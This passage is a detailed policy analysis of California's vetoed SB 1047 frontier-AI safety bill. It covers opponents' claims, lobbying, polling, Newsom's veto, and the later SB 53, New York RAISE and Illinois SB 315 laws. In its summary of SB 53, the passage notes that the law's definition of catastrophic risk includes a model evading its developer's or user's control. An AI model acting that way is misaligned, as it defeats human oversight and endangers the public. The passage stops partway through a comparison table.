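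The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded "this threshold" and that the number would soon triple. It meant the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. Their developers had trained them from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied instead, and no known model had reached it.

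A startup that fine-tuned a covered model using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations would not have counted as a developer, so the claim that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way was also wrong.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would cover more and more startups as computing got cheaper under Moore's Law, the tendency of chips to double their number of transistors about every two years. But cheaper computing would have brought fewer new models under the bill, which covered them only if they cost more than $100 million to train. The firm had a point about fine-tuning, because the July text set no minimum cost for it. If prices halved every two years, fine-tuning that cost $30 million in 2024 would cost $7.5 million four years later and still bring duties under the bill. The August amendments fixed this by setting a $10 million minimum.

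Lofgren and Eshoo instead worried that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would have the most influence over the regulators and could use it to protect their position. Ng was similarly worried about the five-member Board of Frontier Models, which he called a great target for lobbying. These concerns about a small board and a few powerful companies also applied to the final version, though critics could hardly fault the bill both for covering startups and for leaving them out.

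Startups were more exposed to SB 1047's effects on other companies than to its direct requirements. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Y Combinator event that open models let more small companies bring their ideas to market. If Meta had kept a future model private because of SB 1047, companies with no duties under the bill would have lost access to it. The harm to startups would therefore have depended mostly on how many open releases the bill prevented.

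### The claim that developers could go to jail

The claim was originally based on a real clause. An early version of the bill in the California Legislature's records required an annual certification of compliance, which, according to the official summary, would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury". By 3 July the bill explicitly required both the annual certification and the one due after a model's release to be made under penalty of perjury. The annual certification included the signing executive's assessment of the model's risks.

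On 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with its partner Anjney Midha that contained two versions of the claim that developers could go to jail. According to the introduction, a developer that misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new state agency could be jailed for perjury. That was correct if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In the interview itself, Midha objected to "criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad", and said that no rational founder or academic would risk "jail time" to advance the technology. The bill did not make developers criminally liable for what their users did.

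Y Combinator and about 140 startups signed a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*).

Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July, calling Y Combinator's statement categorically false and a scare tactic. He explained that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury. Brookings supports him by citing California's definition, which requires that the defendant "willfully" stated that the information was true while knowing that it was false.

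In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about deliberate conduct but stood by its statement that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases". It argued that the certification required judgments about uncertain risks, and that an executive might be prosecuted for leaving out a serious danger, however unlikely. Lawyers would therefore tell their clients to list every conceivable danger, making the certifications less informative. In its letter of 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association made only the narrower claim, warning of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities" (NVCA 2024). Ng also raised the prospect of jail but noted that a developer could rely on expert advice to show that it had not intended to lie.

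Under the bill as it stood before the August amendments, a senior executive of a company with a covered model could have faced a perjury charge for signing a certification he knew to be false, such as one stating that the company had run a bioweapons test when it had not. Honestly reporting that the risk was low would not have been perjury, even if a terrorist later used the model. The hardest case would have been an executive who certified a low risk after telling colleagues privately that he thought it was high. Ordinary engineers and startups below the thresholds would not have had to sign anything.

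After the legislature removed the perjury clause, even the narrow version of the argument was no longer true. A coalition of industry groups acknowledged the change in a letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), but maintained that the bill still imposed "untenable liability risks on developers". SB 53 avoided a repeat of the argument the following year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that law prohibits false or misleading statements but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

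### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng said the bill made the "fundamental mistake of regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". The same model can help one person write a poem and another commit fraud, so on this view the law should punish the fraud. Ng wanted legislators to ban deepfake pornography made without consent, set standards for watermarking, and fund more safety research. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for an accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. Andreessen Horowitz added in its letter that federal law already prohibits bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

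Wiener replied to a similar objection from Lofgren by listing other bills. California's legislators had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, including several on deepfakes, and about 30 were still pending in August. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), similarly said that rejecting SB 1047 for ignoring other harms was like rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods.

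Ng's principle works well for deepfakes, where the victim can often identify a culprit and a court can award compensation, but less well for the harms in SB 1047. A terrorist who has killed thousands of people cannot compensate their families and may not care about prison. The developer might have prevented the attack, which is why even Anthropic accepted that developers should share liability when their poor precautions contributed. The bill also covered damage by a model acting with limited human oversight, where there may be no malicious user to punish.

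Midha's comparison with cars also does little to support his argument. Carmakers have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, as the airbag rules in *Geier* show. A rule of zero liability for AI models would treat AI developers more leniently than carmakers.

### Leaving California

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, and OpenAI quoted her in its letter. She and Andreessen Horowitz both pointed to Europe, where Meta had recently decided not to release some models because of its rules. Andreessen Horowitz added that HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters to Texas, that Apple was building a large campus in North Carolina, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023.

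Wiener answered that moving would be pointless, because the bill would apply to any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based. He recalled that opponents of the state's data privacy law had made the same prediction and that the industry had stayed. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill did not mention doing business in California, and concluded that a company could escape it by leaving. The July definition of a developer contained no such condition, but under *National Pork Producers*, a company that moved to Texas and kept selling its model to Californians could not have counted on escaping. The firm also argued in the same letter that the bill placed a tremendous burden on interstate commerce, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that a company could escape the bill by leaving the state.

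A developer could have avoided the bill more reliably by withholding its model from California, and the European example shows that companies sometimes do this. But it would have lost customers in what Wiener called the fifth-largest economy in the world. The examples of companies that moved are weaker evidence because Apple kept its headquarters in California, the job losses came before Wiener introduced the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz did not connect any of the moves to a safety law.

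Because of the veto, no one could test the prediction that SB 1047 would lead companies to leave California or withhold models. SB 53 is not much of a test either, because its maximum civil penalty is $1 million, far below the largest fines in SB 1047. A company that stayed in California under SB 53 might still have left, or withheld a model, under the earlier bill.

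## How opponents reached the governor, and the veto

After both houses passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, its opponents could stop it only by persuading Newsom to veto it by 30 September. In California, a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing by the deadline.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had received enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The last successful override was during Jerry Brown's first period as governor, more than 40 years earlier. Overrides are rare partly because, in election years, legislators finish voting at the end of August and the governor issues most vetoes in September, when they have gone home to campaign. Legislators could have returned to vote on SB 1047 until 30 November. But Democrats held both houses, and anyone who defied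 a Democratic governor would still need him to sign other bills the following year.

Some opponents wrote to Newsom before the legislature's final votes, including eight members of Congress who asked him for a veto two weeks earlier, on 15 August. Newsom later said that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system", and that with a bill like this the outcome depends on "who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but the remark, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, helps explain why both sides tried so hard to reach him.

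### Company lobbying

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California officials on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024, the Los Angeles Times reported. State records don't show how much of that went to SB 1047, because organizations that employ lobbyists only have to report a total for each quarter (CalMatters, 2024). The CalMatters figures imply that all organizations together spent about $252 million in those six months, so the two companies accounted for roughly 0.3 percent.

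Google's spending then jumped to $10.7 million between July and September, the largest quarterly total by any organization in a decade. CalMatters (2024) traced $9.75 million of it to two associations, which ran advertisements against other bills that would have made technology companies pay for news. The remaining $950,000 or so was more than three times Google's quarterly average earlier in the year. Google spread it over more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies, and some of the increase may have gone to SB 1047.

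Meta, which was also fighting the news bills, spent nearly $366,000 in the same quarter. Wiener, who had no reason to play down the opposition, said Google's lobbying against SB 1047 inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company had been more active online.

On 13 September, Google also gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislature had already voted on SB 1047, and Newsom received none of the money, so these contributions do little to explain the bill's fate. For scale, organizations spent a record $540 million on lobbying in California that year, according to CalMatters (2025).

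### Lobbyists, donors and friends

The opponents' personal connections to Newsom were more distinctive than their spending. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney to lobby him for a veto. Kinney is a friend of Newsom, who broke the state's COVID rules in 2020 by attending Kinney's birthday party at The French Laundry, an expensive restaurant. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom.

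Anger about the party helped Newsom's opponents force a 2021 recall election on whether to remove him from office. California does not limit contributions to an official fighting a recall, and more than half a dozen technology executives and investors gave over $100,000 each to help him keep his job. One was Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, reports that Conway gave $200,000 and rallied other technology leaders against the recall.

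Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) names Conway among the investors who fought SB 1047 and notes that he had supported both Wiener and Newsom. Capitol Weekly describes him as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech". His financial interest in the outcome is hard to work out because, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, he owned stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which had given it qualified approval.

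Conway and the others made their recall donations three years before the vote on SB 1047 and more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so it is very unlikely that they were paying for this veto. The donations are better evidence of access, since a governor is likely to take a call from someone who helped save his career.

Newsom had other friends in the industry. Google's founders were on the guest list for his wedding, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. Benioff interviewed him on stage in mid-September, while the bill was on his desk. The bill's supporters could reach him too. Backstage at an AI conference, he heard two leaders in the field argue for and against signing it.

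Trade associations asked for a veto in joint letters. *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (Chamber of Progress, 2024) lists the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and TechFreedom among the organizations that wrote on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote. SIIA and CTA, which said they represented thousands of companies, sent their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) two days later. There were fewer independent opponents than letters. Google and Meta, for instance, belonged to the Chamber of Progress and had also sent their own letters.

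### Democrats in Congress

Zoe Lofgren organized the letter of 15 August and signed it with seven other California Democrats: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual for us, as sitting Members of Congress" to comment on a state bill (quoted by iSideWith). They warned Newsom of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit" (quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Lofgren also personally urged state legislators to reject the bill before a key vote.

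The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She said it would be "more harmful than helpful" to California's efforts to lead on AI, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). The American Prospect could find no earlier time in her decades in Congress when she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill.

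Critics looked for financial motives. The American Prospect examined the 20 largest sources of contributions over the careers of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, and found that $2.7 million had come from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees, and another $1.5 million from software companies whose associations opposed the bill. Google and its staff were the largest source, at nearly $1 million. These totals cover whole careers, though. All three members also represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many constituents work for such companies, and might well have opposed SB 1047 without any contributions.

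Pelosi may have had a financial motive for her statement against the bill, since her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock and options in 2023. White and Korte report that many people expected Wiener to run for her seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine, and saw the statement as an attempt to weaken him. Neither motive is proven, and Pelosi could have had both and still believed what she wrote.

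These Democrats gave Newsom political cover that companies could not. Conway and Andreessen Horowitz had obvious financial interests, so Newsom would have been open to attack from his own party if he had vetoed a safety bill at their request. After mid-August he could point to opposition from the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and a former House speaker. London Breed, San Francisco's Democratic mayor, also opposed the bill, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

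### The supporters

The bill's supporters had little history with Newsom, but they included prominent figures in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who laid the foundations of modern AI, endorsed it in August, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, followed on 26 August, writing that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". His support made it harder for opponents to present the bill as the work of people hostile to technology.

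On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in favor of the bill. They called its requirements "feasible and appropriate", although some of them worked for companies that were telling him the opposite.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union also backed SB 1047. More than 120 people from the film industry, including Mark Hamill and J.J. Abrams, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. SAG-AFTRA's letter focused on AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. Astral Codex Ten found that the later letter from individual actors showed more interest in catastrophic risk. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, over 4,000 supporters called the governor's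 office in September and more than 7,000 people signed a petition.

Astral Codex Ten says the bill failed partly because its opponents had been building political influence for decades, while the AI safety movement was new and had not helped Newsom when he needed it. This explanation comes from a supporter of the bill, but it fits how the two campaigns were run. The supporters gathered endorsements quickly in 2024 but had nothing to match Conway's years of political giving.

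### How the wording changed the polls

Both sides also commissioned polls. Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 percent, mostly because the pollsters described the bill so differently.

The California Chamber of Commerce paid for the least favorable poll. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. He then described a law that would create an agency to "determine how AI models can be developed" and require "small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines". He added that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. He did not mention safety tests, bioweapons or any other reason to support the bill.

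A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. The part about an agency had some basis, because the legislature did not drop the proposed Frontier Model Division until a few days after the poll. But a small startup could hardly have afforded to build a model that the bill covered. Wiener called the question the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen, meaning one designed to change opinions instead of measuring them.

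YouGov's question for Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, was one-sided in the other direction (*Registered Voter Omnibus*, 2024). Respondents read that companies would have to test AI systems "for safety risks before releasing them", add reasonable safeguards if a system could cause a catastrophe, and answer to the Attorney General if they failed. This summary is fairly accurate but includes no argument against the bill.

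The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, ran several polls. In July, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm, then gave arguments from both sides. Respondents read that opponents expected the bill to create needless red tape and accused supporters of "fear mongering."

After critics questioned its polls, AIPI wrote another with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who opposed SB 1047. Respondents to that poll, published as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, read that the bill might cause "centralization of power within the AI industry" by harming open-source AI, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons.

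| Poll | Respondents, 2024 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber | 1,005 likely California voters, 9–12 August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | 1,000 Californians, 9 July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters, 13–14 September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered US voters, 11–13 September | For only | 78% | 12% |

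AIPI also found 65 percent support in early August and 70 percent later that month. YouGov surveyed people nationwide, but that probably made little difference. In May, a David Binder Research poll for the Center for AI Safety had used almost the same description and found 77 percent support among Californians.

The poll with Ball is the best guide to public opinion, because a supporter and an opponent agreed on the wording. It suggests that about three in five California voters favored the bill after hearing the arguments for and against it, but most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them.

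Poll results also depended on the answer options. YouGov's client announced that 80 percent of voters wanted Newsom to sign, but the published results for that question show only "sign it" and "reject it". AIPI's July poll let people say they were unsure, and a third did, while 52 percent wanted him to sign and 14 percent wanted a veto. Excluding the undecided, 79 percent were in favor, almost the same as YouGov's figure.

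The polls also produced different results on who should regulate AI. The Chamber asked respondents to choose between the federal government and the states, and they preferred federal policy by 51 to 25 percent. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 47 percent said yes, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules. Many people apparently preferred a federal law but did not want California to wait for one indefinitely.

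None of this put much electoral pressure on Newsom. In AIPI's July poll, 47 percent said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. Another 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator, but survey respondents often overstate how much a single issue matters to them.

### The veto message

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a day before the deadline. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024).

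This argument has some merit, since training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, hardly anyone in the dispute wanted SB 1047 to cover small models. Opponents had complained all summer that the bill would burden small companies.

Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them. The objection resembles Andrew Ng's argument for regulating uses instead of models, and it has the same weakness when the user is a terrorist. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, adds that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. His summary leaves out the audits and the duty of reasonable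 care, but it fairly answers the claim that the bill imposed strict rules on basic functions.

The two objections imply different changes to the bill. California would have to regulate more developers to cover dangerous small models, and loosen its rules for large models to exempt basic functions. Newsom could have met both aims with a law based on the risk of each model and use, but it would have been far more ambitious than SB 1047, and he did not propose one.

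Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He rejected OpenAI's central argument, that the state had no role in addressing national security risks from AI. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress," as long as it was based on evidence and science.

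Newsom adopted few of the opponents' specific arguments. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but did not mention open models, prison or companies leaving the state. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the decision and repeated that AI was a federal matter, although Newsom had just said that California might have to act alone. The opponents had won the veto, but Newsom had not promised to reject the next bill.

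Newsom also announced a group of experts to help design new rules. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Teri Olle, who directs one of the organizations that sponsored the bill, told Politico it was ironic to give this job to outspoken opponents. Li answered that it would be ironic to design safeguards without the people building AI. She added that if startup founders had a conflict of interest, so did the large technology companies that already dominated such discussions.

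### Three explanations

The best-supported explanation is that Newsom thought the bill threatened an industry California depended on. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness," he told Benioff in September, before the veto. He had also vetoed two bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, one in 2023 and the other the day before he vetoed SB 1047. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, many of whom made their money in technology, so he had a budgetary reason to protect the industry regardless of lobbying.

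Newsom's objection to size thresholds is less convincing as the deciding reason for the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also identifies frontier models by training compute. But SB 53 imposed lighter duties, so he may have been more willing to accept an imperfect threshold.

Transformer argues that Newsom gave in to pressure from Silicon Valley's billionaires. Opponents had the access to apply that pressure, through Kinney, Conway and others, but there is no evidence that they changed his mind. He had not promised to sign the bill, and White and Korte call the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year. He also did not always do what the industry wanted. In the same month as the veto, he signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, which the Chamber of Progress opposed. Lobbying may have strengthened a view he already held, and the letters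 from Congress made it safer for him to act on it.

The third explanation is that Newsom was thinking of running for president. He could not seek a third term as governor, and a national campaign would need wealthy donors. Catie Stewart, a political consultant, told Politico that it was "a scary thing" for a future candidate to anger so many of them. But she used to work for Wiener, and she was describing the incentive, not anything Newsom had told her. Two things weakened that incentive. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee that September, and if she had won, Newsom would probably have had to wait until 2032 for an open primary. Hollywood is also a major source of Democratic money, and many of its best-known figures were asking him to sign.

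## The state laws that passed after the veto

The experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published their final report in June 2025. By then Wiener had introduced a second bill, SB 53, sponsored by Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Assembly amendments of 5 September added the bill's central part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

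The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, begins with findings in which the legislature credits the experts with "sound principles" and endorses public information about frontier models, protection for whistleblowers and reports to the government after incidents. The law has provisions on all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) concludes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the experts' report. The experts had also argued for outside assessment of models, but SB 53 only requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors.

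Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied much of the law.

### Publishing a plan and following it

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased model weights. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

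With each new model, the developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 1047 would have required a risk statement only once a year after a model's first use.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

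Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, but the two also impose different kinds of duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety framework it writes for itself. Suppose a company's framework says it will release a model with serious bioweapons abilities behind a simple filter, and the company does so. The Attorney General cannot fine it for the weak filter, because it followed its framework. People harmed by the model could still sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

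The revenue test also changes who is covered. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a company that spent $300 million training a frontier model while earning only $50 million a year. Under SB 53, that company must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but it does not need a safety framework and is not subject to the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. A company with billions in revenue that trained a frontier model for $60 million would have been exempt from SB 1047 but is covered by SB 53.

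California laws usually take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the veto delayed published safety plans, incident reports and new whistleblower protections by about a year. The whistleblower protections that passed cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but not the contractors and unpaid advisers whom SB 1047 included. The legislature also revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster, again with a 14-member consortium and dependent on later funding. It did not revive the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement or the checks on cloud customers.

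SB 53 also matches three requests that the legislature had refused Anthropic in 2024: it doesn't require cloud providers to check their customers, it allows 15 days to report incidents, and it uses a closed list of harms. It is lighter than Anthropic's 2024 proposal in one respect, because it leaves out shared liability after a catastrophe. These matches suggest that Anthropic may have influenced the bill, but legislators trying to win the signature of a governor who had vetoed SB 1047 might have written much the same bill without Anthropic.

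### The companies and SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the final votes. OpenAI had asked for a different approach in a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had announced that it would sign the code and had committed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models. Lehane also wanted smaller developers exempted from rules that large companies could more easily afford.

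SB 53 adopted a much narrower version of Lehane's proposal. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal standard instead of California's, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard violates California law. Under Lehane's proposal, the state would have accepted a developer's signature on another framework as sufficient, whether or not that framework was as strict as California's.

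The letter did not mention SB 53 by name or ask for a veto, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against the bill.

In the same month as the letter, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 the year before. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. Calvin made it public in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, and wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private communications about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticized it, including The Midas Project.

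Jason Kwon, responding for OpenAI, said that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether Musk was involved. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money and Musk, but it is less convincing as a reason to demand messages about a state bill that had no bearing on OpenAI's corporate structure. There is no sign that the subpoenas weakened SB 53, which passed a few weeks later. Still, answering a large company's lawyers is expensive for a small group and could make other groups more cautious.

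### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required developers to put safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, even if nobody had been hurt.

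Two law firms give misleading accounts of New York's RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists annual audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions that Governor Hochul's amendments removed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also describes an audit requirement. Both provisions were in an earlier draft published by the New York State Senate, but lawmakers dropped them before they passed the bill and before Hochul had any say over the final text.

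Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism had some basis, since the bill did not specify which safeguards were "appropriate" or which risks were "unreasonable". She could have asked lawmakers to define those terms. Instead, she offered a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

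After a stalemate, lawmakers regained a few provisions. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas California asks only how they approach them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee the law. The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and a test based on computing costs that would have covered well-funded startups and Chinese developers with little revenue.

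Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley notes that the new office has broad power to write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, a power California did not give its own agency. New York could therefore expand what companies must disclose without passing another law.

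City & State reports that powerful AI developers obtained significant changes to SB 53, and quotes Gounardes accusing "tech and venture capital" of trying to write New York's law themselves. It does not link any of the New York cuts to a particular company's request. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* names Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among the bill's critics. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support once Hochul agreed to sign a version close to California's. Other parts of the industry remained hostile to the sponsors, and a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz had already announced a campaign against Bores.

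### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois's SB 315 includes the provision that California lost to the veto and New York dropped in drafting. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to anintent, a blog citing NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. He said Congress had failed to act because many of its members were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, according to the Daily Herald.

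From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

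The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's disclosure rules and its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. An audit could therefore expose a company that skips the tests it promised, but a company that promises very little and does it could pass. SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard of care they had not written themselves.

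Safety experts quoted in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* said SB 315 would be the country's leading check on major AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unsettled standards and harm to open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

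California then passed two laws about auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to evaluate AI risks, and to set the criteria by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. The laws could still help Illinois, where audits will need qualified firms, though California's criteria may come too late for the first round.

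### The five texts side by side

A dagger in the table marks a provision that a named company or investor had asked lawmakers to remove or relax. The daggers on the deadline and on injunctions reflect Anthropic's objections, and the one on damages reflects Anjney Midha's call for zero liability. The New York and Illinois columns have no daggers because the reporting on those bills does not link requests to specific provisions.

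| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; some fine-tuners | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
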